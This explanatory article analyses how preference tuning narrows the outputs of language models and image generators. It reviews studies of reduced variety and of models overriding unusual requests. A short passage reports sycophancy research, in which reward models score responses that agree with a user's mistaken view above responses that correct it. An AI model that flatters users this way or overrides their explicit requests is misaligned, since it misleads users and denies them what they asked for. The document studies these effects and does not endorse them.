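# Preference tuning and the pull of generative models toward typical outputs over user intent

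## How preference tuning works, and two things it can cost

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of language models and image generators. People compare outputs and mark the better one, and training then moves the model toward outputs like those they marked. This makes the systems much more pleasant to use, but it can also keep users from getting what they asked for. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a blurred, muddy, badly composed photograph because the picture should look like a half-remembered evening. The generator returns a sharp, well-lit, balanced photograph, which is good but doesn't suit the user's purpose. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on image generators, report that models tuned toward general taste often do this, and note that photographers use blur on purpose to convey motion or mood.

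A different problem is visible only across many outputs. A tuned model may answer the same open question in nearly the same way every time, so that a thousand people who ask for a joke get the same few jokes. A model can have either of the two problems without the other, so they shouldn't be grouped together as "loss of diversity".

### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the web, so it responds to a prompt by continuing it like a document. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, plant breeders'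 rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the full assistant training, gives only the name and the dates in office.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for most of that difference in format. The model continues training on the same prediction task, but on example prompts with good answers to imitate, and only the words of the answer count toward the error. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe many later models follow, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other language models. Image generators can go through a similar stage. LDM2.1, one of the models that Teotia, Ross and colleagues tested in *DIMCIM* (2025), was trained on about five billion images and then trained further on a set of attractive ones.

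Imitation is limited because its examples never show a worse answer next to a better one. Preference tuning adds that comparison. Usually, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. Some rating forms also let raters indicate how strong their preference is. An early form at Anthropic had eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the company reduced these to a win or loss before training. The image service Midjourney shows users several pictures for each prompt, and Lambert describes companies of this kind using the picture a user selects as training data.

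Each comparison records only which answer a rater preferred, so both answers may be wrong or both may be fine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that the format may hide how strong the preference was.

There are two common ways to use these comparisons. The older one first trains a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model adapted to give any output a single quality score, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A KL penalty, a term in the objective that grows as the model moves away from its starting version, limits how far it changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, needs no separate reward model. It trains the language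 model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

Neither route gives the model the rater's reasons. Suppose the prompt is "a dog on a beach" and the rater picks a crisp picture over a smeared one. The rater may have thought the crisp picture matched the prompt better, or may prefer crisp pictures whatever the prompt. On ordinary prompts, both explanations nearly always predict the same choice, so the data can't show which is right. Only unusual requests can separate them, meaning clear requests for something that most users would not want or most training examples do not show. Almost by definition, such requests are scarce in the data.

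Quality control can filter out even more of the unusual preferences. Guo and colleagues give the example of HPSv3, a reward model for images. Its developers admitted only raters who agreed with professional artists 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This is a reasonable way to remove careless ratings, but it also removes honest disagreement, including any from raters who like ugly or strange images.

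Raters also have biases that can pass into the finished model. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, for certain formatting and for answers that flatter the user's opinions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes developers repeating this sequence many times, with new comparisons and new reward models each time. The rater is now often another language model, which costs far less than a human but may bring its own biases. Developers of the leading commercial models have not made public how much human judgement goes into them.

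### Reinforcement learning without raters

Much of the reinforcement learning used to train current models involves no human preferences. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program can extract the final number from the answer and compare it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk that accompanies the textbook, that a checking function replaces the reward model and the training loop is otherwise the same. Many of these recipes drop the KL penalty, since a correct answer is much harder to fake than a high score from a reward model.

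OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made training on checkable answers standard for reasoning models, and its share of total training has grown since. So when a recent model produces a narrower range of outputs than its base model, human taste is one of several possible causes. The open Olmo 3 family is useful for separating these causes because its developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes two branches that go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A third branch, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

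Checks can reward a model for following even an odd instruction. One of Lambert's examples is a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, which a few lines of code can verify. No check that simple can verify that a photograph is badly composed. This kind of training therefore probably helps with rules a program can test but changes little in matters of taste.

### Variety and fidelity

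Output variety is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Fidelity is how fully an output has the features the user asked for. One output is enough to judge fidelity, but measuring variety takes several. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when variety falls so far that most answers cluster around one or a few likely ones.

| | High fidelity | Low fidelity |
|---|---|---|
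| **Low variety** | One stock joke for "tell me a joke", but an odd instruction followed exactly | The same polished photograph, however much blur the user asks for |
| **High variety** | Many different stories, each within the strange rule the user set | Birds in many poses for a plain prompt, but not the pose the user names |

The joke in the table has a real history. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in early 2023, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes they collected were the same 25. The one about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field appeared 140 times. But when they asked for a joke about machine learning, ChatGPT wrote one about a neural network in therapy for overfitting, and repeating that request produced different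 jokes. These topical jokes were often weak, and the researchers tried only a handful, by hand, on a model that is now very old. The repetition finding is still cited. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a contest for joke-writing systems, cites the 25 jokes as a reason to penalize near-duplicates.

Teotia and colleagues measured the two properties separately in image generators. They wrote plain and detailed prompts about 30 kinds of everyday object. A plain prompt, such as "a table in a living room", tests what the model draws by default, while a detailed prompt that names a colour, material or state tests whether it can draw what was requested. Given plain prompts, every model they tested drew mostly wooden tables, though models could draw glass ones when asked. They also found the opposite failure. One model drew birds with closed wings in response to plain prompts but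 struggled to draw them on request, and another did the same with full refrigerators.

Variety and fidelity can also move in opposite directions. Image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and anyone can change it without retraining the model. When Teotia and colleagues raised it from 2.0 to 7.5 on one model, their fidelity score rose from 0.261 to 0.315 and their variety score fell from 0.839 to 0.802. The shifts are modest, but we can't tell from reduced diversity alone whether users got more or less of what they asked for.

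Counting exact repeats understates how similar outputs are, because it misses repeats that are worded differently. ChatGPT has told one joke about why the bicycle fell over and another about why it couldn't stand up by itself, both with the answer that it was two-tired. Measuring semantic similarity catches this. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then measures how close two embeddings are. The embeddings of the two bicycle jokes should be close together, and that of the scarecrow joke should be farther away.

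The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), turns such pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. Four copies of one joke score 1, four unrelated jokes score 4, and two copies each of two unrelated jokes score 2. Three scarecrows and one bicycle score about 1.75, less than 2 because the sample is uneven. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all *n* outputs, divided by *n*. In these simple cases, the nonzero eigenvalues are each distinct joke's share of the sample.

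Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from the Olmo 3 models. Across their tasks, the base model scored about 3.4 and the fully trained versions about 1.8. The score depends on the similarity measure used, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, likewise treats it as a summary of the similarity table. The score also doesn't measure whether the answers match the request. Sixteen crisp photographs of different beaches would score well even if the user had asked for blur, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

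### Defaults, overrides and the training data

Users never specify everything, and a default is whatever the model supplies for a feature the user left unstated. For example, "a table in a living room" leaves the material open, and wood is a sensible default. An override occurs when the user clearly requests something unusual and the model produces a conventional output instead, even though it is able to produce the unusual one. Guo and colleagues are otherwise harsh critics of tuning toward general taste, but they accept general taste as a default and object only when it overrides an explicit instruction. Some cases are ambiguous. "A moody photograph" might or might not mean blur, so a sharp picture is at worst a poor guess.

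A failure to follow a prompt counts as an override only if the model was able to comply. In tests by Teotia and colleagues, Flow-Int, one of the smallest models, could not reliably draw a convertible car, while larger models could. All of the models put pillows on beds described as "without pillows". These failures of fidelity look like gaps in skill or trouble with negation, which can occur without any influence from people's taste. Signs that a model could have complied include success with another wording, or a less heavily tuned related model that follows the same prompt.

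Even where a model's pull toward typical outputs is real, it may predate preference tuning. Teotia and colleagues took a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public collection of captioned web images, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the skew in its pictures and the skew in the collection. Ceramic bowls, for instance, were common in both and wooden ones rare. Flying birds were an exception, since they were fairly common in the training images but the model seldom drew one unprompted. Guo and colleagues propose that demographic skew comes mainly from the original training data and aesthetic skew from preference tuning. That split seems too simple, because Teotia and colleagues left people out of their prompts and the training data still predicted the model's defaults.

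The 25 jokes have the same ambiguity. All of them were already on the web in the same wording, so they would have appeared many times in a base model's training data before any rater gave feedback. But ChatGPT had also been through preference tuning, which could have turned a slight tendency to tell the scarecrow joke into a fixed habit. Jentzsch and Kersting had access only to the tuned model, so they could not tell how much pretraining and tuning each contributed.

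## Why optimizing for approval concentrates a model's outputs

The preference-tuning objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate what a perfectly trained model would do for any set of rewards. The solution shows how tuning could make a model repeat the scarecrow joke.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, training searches for the model that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

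Expected reward is the average score of the tuned model's outputs. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of log(tuned probability / starting probability) over those same outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

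The solution is

tuned probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove it in a few lines. Dividing the objective by β and gathering everything under one logarithm leaves log Z minus the KL divergence between the tuned model and the distribution above. Log Z doesn't depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best model is the one that matches this distribution exactly. DPO has the same solution on paper. Nothing in the formula is specific to text, so it holds equally for an image generator tuned on this objective.

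Z cancels when we compare two outputs. The log of their tuned odds is the log of their starting odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose two jokes start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. After tuning, that joke is about 1.1 times as likely as the other at β = 1, 2.7 times at β = 0.1, and 22,000 times at β = 0.01. So when the penalty is weak (small β), a small difference in reward can make the model produce the higher-reward output almost every time.

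### A taste for the familiar

People tend to like what they have met before, and text that is easy to take in strikes them as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, cite psychological research on both tendencies and argue that they give raters a typicality bias, a preference for familiar output when quality is otherwise equal. They write the reward as

reward = usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model),

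plus some noise that cancels out later. The base model's probability for an answer serves as a measure of how typical that answer is. The number α is the strength of the bias.

Substituting this reward into the solution turns the α term into the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. The solution already includes the starting model's probability as a factor, so if the starting model is the base model, each output's probability is raised to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally useful answers, this is the only change, and for any positive α it makes the most likely answers more likely and the rest less likely.

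To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair answering the same prompt and having the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical. Estimates from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, were somewhat lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

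Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With α at 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the shares become about 97, 3 and 0.2 percent. With β at 1, they would be 59, 27 and 14 percent.

The 97 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), but the exponent in their derivation applies to the probability of the whole output. If raters respond to the per-token average and each joke is 20 tokens long, the same α and β give an exponent of only about 1.3, and the shares become 55, 28 and 17 percent. The derivation also assumes that the α term and the KL penalty refer to the same model, but preference tuning usually starts from an SFT model, so in practice they refer to two different models.

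It's also uncertain how much of α reflects a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, detail or length, and any of these may correlate with higher likelihood under a base model. The regression on matched pairs didn't control for them. Zhang and colleagues looked at four more preference datasets and found that the preferred answer was the likelier one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But most of these datasets lack separate correctness ratings, so good answers may simply be likelier than bad ones. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, one of the four, so that dataset is weak evidence about people's preferences. The evidence that α is positive seems strong, but the evidence for its size and cause is much weaker.

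### How a majority becomes nearly everyone

Outputs can also concentrate when raters don't favor the familiar but simply disagree. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log of the odds of raters preferring one output to another equals the difference between their rewards. If raters split 60 to 40, a perfectly fitted reward model gives the two outputs rewards that differ by log(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the solution multiplies that difference by ten. Two outputs that started out equally likely end up at odds of 58 to 1, so the majority's choice gets about 98 percent of their combined probability. Slocum and colleagues prove that, for two outputs, the tuned probability of each is proportional to its starting probability times *p* to the power 1/β, where *p* is the share of raters who prefer that output.

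The share of outputs that goes to the majority's choice, from equal starting odds, depends heavily on β:

| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Some of this amplification is useful. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset with a 37 percent rate of disagreement between raters, much of which researchers attribute to random error. If 40 percent of raters chose an output by mistake, the model should ignore their choices, as a majority vote would. But if those raters really preferred that output, people who share their preference get it only about 2 percent of the time, unless the prompt shows which group they belong to.

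Majority amplification can favor either typical or unusual outputs, depending on what most raters prefer. If most raters preferred the stranger of two stories, the tuned model would produce that story almost every time, making its outputs less varied but more unusual.

Xiao and colleagues show that a large β causes its own distortion. At β = 1, with a reward that captures raters' preferences perfectly, the tuned odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose the starting model favours coffee over tea 90 to 10 when a user asks for a drink, while raters prefer tea 60 to 40. The tuned model still suggests coffee 86 percent of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model gives one option nearly all the probability and the raters' preferences make almost no difference.

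Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting odds by drawing pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model very often gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so the odds between two long responses can be enormous even if both make the same recommendation. They suspect that differences in length explain much of the pattern. The odds that would matter to users are those between opinions or kinds of story, which these pairs don't measure.

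A low β exaggerates the majority's preference, a high β preserves any imbalance in the starting model, and no value avoids both distortions. Slocum and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty, which has one part that encourages the model to spread its outputs and another that pulls it toward the starting model. Lowering β to give the reward more weight also weakens the encouragement to spread. Their proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, sets the strength of each part separately.

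### Equal rewards and weak penalties

If two outputs earn exactly the same reward, the factor exp(reward / β) is the same for both, so tuning leaves their relative odds unchanged. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for every value of β. If a model is 15 times as likely to solve a problem by algebra as by geometry before tuning, and both solutions are right, the ideal tuned model is still 15 times as likely to use algebra.

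The result bears most directly on training with checkable answers, where every correct answer earns 1. This training removes wrong answers but preserves the existing imbalance among right ones without increasing it, so the title's "designed to mode collapse" is a rather strong description. The phrase fits better where rewards differ and the penalty is weak. With β at 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally probable before training, so nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring output or outputs.

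They also show that an output the starting model favours and one the reward favours become equally likely when the gap in reward equals β times the log of the starting odds. In one of their simulations, the initially likelier group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer group had a reward of 1. The formula gives a break-even β of about 0.13, and the trained model did switch from favouring the first group to favouring the second between 0.15 and 0.10.

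Without a KL penalty, as in many recipes for checkable answers, this solution no longer applies. Every mixture of correct answers earns the maximum reward, so the objective does not favour an even mixture over a single answer, and the result depends on the path that training takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses that path in a simplified model, where the push an output receives is its current probability times its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the average. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, and the only two correct answers have probabilities of 30 and 10 percent, the average reward is 0.4. Both correct answers then have an advantage of 0.6, but their pushes are 0.18 and 0.06, so the gap between them widens although they are equally good.

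*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in a toy experiment with three correct outputs and several wrong ones. The experiment used GRPO, a common training method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. More likely correct outputs were sampled more often and so received larger updates, and the probability eventually concentrated on the correct output that was most likely at the start.

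Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call this collapse inevitable whatever the KL penalty. Their proof covers only the objective without a penalty, and adding one pulls the model back toward its starting odds. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a right answer shrinks toward zero. Still, a model can lose variety during training even where the ideal solution would have kept it.

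### When an unusual request loses

This argument concerns the variety of a model's outputs. It may also explain override, where a user asks for a blurred picture and gets a sharp one, but that depends on how much reward blurred pictures get when the prompt asks for them.

The typicality term alone does little to push the model away from the request. It measures how likely an output is given the prompt, and the likely outputs for a prompt requesting a blurred, muddy photograph are blurred, muddy photographs. So typicality bias predicts that the model will follow an unusual request in the most ordinary way, perhaps by giving everyone who asks for a blurred photograph the same blurred street lamps.

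There is an exception because the exponent applies to individual outputs, not to kinds of output. Suppose a base model follows an odd request 80 percent of the time, in 16 different ways with a probability of 5 percent each, and gives one stock answer the other 20 percent of the time. The stock answer is then the most likely single output. With the exponent of 6.7 from the joke example, the model would follow the request only about 0.15 percent of the time. With the milder exponent of 1.3, it would follow the request about 73 percent of the time. Typicality bias could therefore cause some overrides when there are many ways to comply but the conventional answer is always the same. How often this happens depends on the size of the exponent, which is the least certain part of the estimate.

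When the base model clearly favours the requested output, preference tuning can override the request only if it uses a different kind of reward, one that scores the wrong output higher. We can think of this reward as the sum of two parts, one for how well the output fits the prompt and one for general appeal, such as sharpness or a pleasant tone, regardless of the prompt. If a user asks for a blurry picture, a sharp one scores lower on fit, but it still earns a higher total reward if its advantage in appeal is larger.

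In an example with invented numbers, a model has only two possible outputs, and before tuning it favours the requested one over the conventional one by 20 to 1. If the net reward is 0.5 against the requested output and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies those odds by exp(−5), which lowers them to about 0.13 to 1. The user then gets the requested output about one time in eight. At this β, the break-even point of GX-Chen and colleagues is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30, and any net reward above that makes the conventional output more likely. With β at 1, the same net reward of 0.5 would leave the odds at about 12 to 1 in favour of the requested output.

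On the Bradley–Terry scale, a net reward of 0.5 means that 62 percent of raters would pick the conventional output even when they can see the unusual prompt, and the break-even point corresponds to 57 percent. Careful raters might seldom make that choice, but a reward model has to extrapolate to requests that were rare in its data, and it may reward the same generally appealing qualities it learned to reward on ordinary requests.

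Image reward models provide some evidence of this. Guo and colleagues took photographs with traits most people consider ugly from a professional photography collection, and wrote two captions for each, one that described the ugly style and one that left it out. An image generator made a clean picture from the plain caption. The reward model HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that asked for the ugly style, and scored the clean picture significantly higher. This is the condition for override, because the clean picture came from a prompt without the requested style. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because one image was a real photograph and the other was generated. The gap was much larger than when both images were generated, and Guo and colleagues think this is because even deliberately ugly generated images keep some polish.

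*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) isolates one kind of appeal. The researchers edited 100 base images of faces to vary 40 attributes, producing 16,000 images, and scored them with seven models that developers use to judge or train image generators. The models favored attractive faces whatever the caption said. The bias was weaker in ImageReward, whose raters were given the instructions that put the least weight on personal taste. This fits the idea that the bias comes from what raters were asked to judge, although the researchers caution that some edits may have come out better than others.

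Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, is a parallel in text. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts slanted toward a mistaken view. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. A general bias toward agreement thus outweighed the need for correction on those prompts but not on the rest. Whether a model overrides an unusual request may likewise depend on the particular request.

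Preference tuning may also override a user's instructions in a way the formula leaves out. The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on ordinary prompts can change its response to unusual ones. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday dilemmas that have one answer for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained language models to choose one side, using prompts that mentioned no perspective, and then told the models to answer from the other. At first the models could follow instructions to take either side. With more training, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction, even on topics absent from the training data. In both DPO and reinforcement learning, a weaker KL penalty made this worse. SFT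 on one-sided answers had the same effect, so a narrow enough set of examples can cause it without any reward.

These failures may not count as overrides, since a model can override an instruction only if it could have followed it. In most cases, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested side. But a little extra training on that matching task raised Llama-3.1's scores from near zero to over 90 percent, both at matching and at following the instruction. Some models that failed at multiple choice could still argue for the other side in their own words. The ability seems mostly to have become hard to elicit rather than to have disappeared. The training was also far more one-sided than any commercial recipe, and the multiple-choice scores reflect a shrinking part of what the models would have written, because in most of the reinforcement learning setups the models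 ended up giving the two answer letters less than 40 percent of their probability.

### Why real models differ from the ideal solution

The formula takes the reward as given, but a real reward model can reflect more than raters' preferences, because it can inherit leanings from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma and finds that they differ in how they value agency (roughly, getting ahead) and communion (getting along). More preference data reduced the difference, but a striking gap remained in one pair of models trained on over 630,000 preferences. That pair's training included a step that may have protected the original leanings, and the comparison covers only two families of base model. Still, some of what looks like raters' taste in a tuned model may have come from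 pretraining through the reward model.

Models also differ in how varied their outputs are before preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can be more or less varied than the human data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that SFT moved them closer to the right level in both cases. Preference tuning can narrow an SFT model's outputs somewhat without users losing anything if the outputs are still too varied, but not if they are already too narrow.

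Training can fail for reasons unrelated to the ideal solution. Methods such as DPO compare a chosen response with a rejected one, so a change that affects both equally barely changes the training loss. *ECHO* (2026) traces a severe collapse in vocabulary to one such change, a shift in the model's internal state that makes one token more likely than the tokens the base model would have predicted. The models could still rank pairs of responses well while their generated text deteriorated. Ranking accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an outside judge's verdict across training runs, so a developer who monitored only ranking accuracy would miss the collapse. The evidence spans 17 lines of base model but only two datasets.

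Developers also stop training before the model reaches the ideal solution. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the model is still moving toward a distorted target. How far it moves depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the value of β, which developers don't publish for most commercial models. The formula gives only the direction of the pull, so finding out how far a model moved requires measuring it before and after tuning.

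## Models compared before and after tuning

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early comparison posted by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, examines OpenAI's base model davinci and text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies each time, to the effect that the question has no one answer, and it often gave the next word a probability above 99 percent. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 heavily favored 97.

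Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen, didn't restore the missing answers. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense. Janus also rewrote some replies partway through and let the model continue. The model usually adapted to the new wording for a while, then returned to much the same ending, sometimes word for word.

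Janus originally blamed RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model) in the post's title, but later learned that OpenAI had not used it on text-davinci-002 and added a correction at the top. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Raters' taste could still have narrowed the model's outputs, but only by determining which examples it imitated. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, and some cases where RLHF models gave less predictable outputs than base models.

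Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference on instruction-following tasks, so their results don't show that RLHF reduces variety in general.

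### Olmo 3 at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues made a finer comparison using 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. They ran each on 15 tasks that included maths, code, news summaries, stories and contested opinions, and measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of a model's 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO.

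| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

SFT removes the most variety in both full lines, but it also comes earlier, when there is more to remove. DPO reduced variety in the Think line by only 4 points because little was left. That was about a tenth of the remaining variety, compared with more than a third in the Instruct line.

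Instruct's 38-point loss is also misleading on its own, because its SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62 points, and the second round of SFT raised variety from 38 to 62 percent of the base level.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. This explanation is plausible, and the same three researchers had already seen something similar in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). There, they adapted models to a new subject using preference pairs in which a larger model's answer always counted as the better one. The adapted models did better on the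 new subject, but their outputs became far less varied. However, Instruct's examples also leave out the written reasoning, its SFT stage started from a different checkpoint, and some of its DPO pairs are different, so comparing the two Olmo lines can't isolate the effect of using more sources.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of human taste either. Some of Instruct's examples were written by GPT models that had been through preference tuning, so imitating them could pass on the effects of that tuning even in a stage without comparisons. Some of the pairs in Instruct's DPO stage also came from a GPT model's judgements. The 38 and 23 points therefore don't separate the loss due to imitation from the loss due to people's preferences.

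The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but improved much less. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems on the first try, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the finished Think model. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards can evidently leave variety mostly intact, at least when it changes the model this little.

### Better stories, fewer of them

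The average over 15 tasks doesn't show that, for writing and opinion, most of the loss came at SFT in both lines. Four of the tasks are open-ended, covering stories, general instructions, contested topics and everyday user requests. On these, the Instruct line lost 47 to 65 points at SFT and only 2 to 15 at DPO. DPO's large effects were on news summaries, algebra, geometry, predicting the output of code, and questions that invite a common misconception.

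On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers had a Vendi score of 6.9, which means they were about as varied as seven completely different stories. The finished models in both lines scored about 2.6. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared individual stories for quality, it preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's over 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero models still scored about 7 for variety but won only about half of their quality comparisons.

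Each comparison involved one story from each model, so repetition across stories could not count against the tuned models. Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless, since a base model given a story prompt may ramble or write something that isn't a story. Stories have no correct answer to check against, so we can't tell how many of the seven were worth reading.

The tuned models' wording became more varied. On story prompts in the Think line, a measure of how many different words and phrases appear across the answers rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the answers' meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader comparing two drafts phrase by phrase could easily miss how similar they are in meaning.

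Sampling settings don't explain the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The base model's outputs were slightly more varied at 1.0, so using that setting would make the gap larger.

They also switched off the Think models' written reasoning to test whether it made the answers alike, and report that this restored no variety. Variety changed little on most tasks, but their scores for summaries of Reddit posts contradict the claim. On those summaries, switching off the reasoning doubled the finished Think model's variety from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety may not have been useful.

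### Wrong answers and real narrowing

A fall in variety can be an improvement. Suppose a base model answers a maths problem 16 times and gets it right eight times. The eight wrong answers contain different mistakes, which raises the variety score. Training that eliminates these wrong answers lowers the score without removing anything useful.

To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety twice, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. On the grade-school maths problems, variety fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model among all answers, and from 0.135 to 0.050 among correct ones. Most of the fall therefore remained when wrong answers were excluded.

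Karouzos and colleagues put the share of real narrowing at 83 percent on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, 57 to 64 percent on maths, and 38 percent and under 10 percent on two coding tests, MBPP and HumanEval respectively. Their published scores for the finished models imply a higher share on some tasks, including over 60 percent on MBPP, so the highest and lowest figures are more reliable than those in between.

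When a model's right answers become more alike, sampling several answers to a problem helps less. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on the maths problems from 56 to 80 percent, because its wrong answers varied while its right answers agreed. The same method raised the finished Think model's score by less than half a point, both because the model was already right most of the time and because its 16 answers were so alike that the extra 15 added almost no information.

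Of these tasks, IFEval comes closest to measuring fidelity. Its prompts contain rules that a program can check, such as limits on format. The base model followed all the rules on its first attempt 45 percent of the time, the finished Think model 79 percent and the finished Instruct model 82 percent. Over the same training, the variety of responses to these prompts fell by roughly half. This is good evidence that a loss of variety doesn't imply a loss of fidelity, though some of the test material overlaps with the training data, so the gain in rule-following may be inflated.

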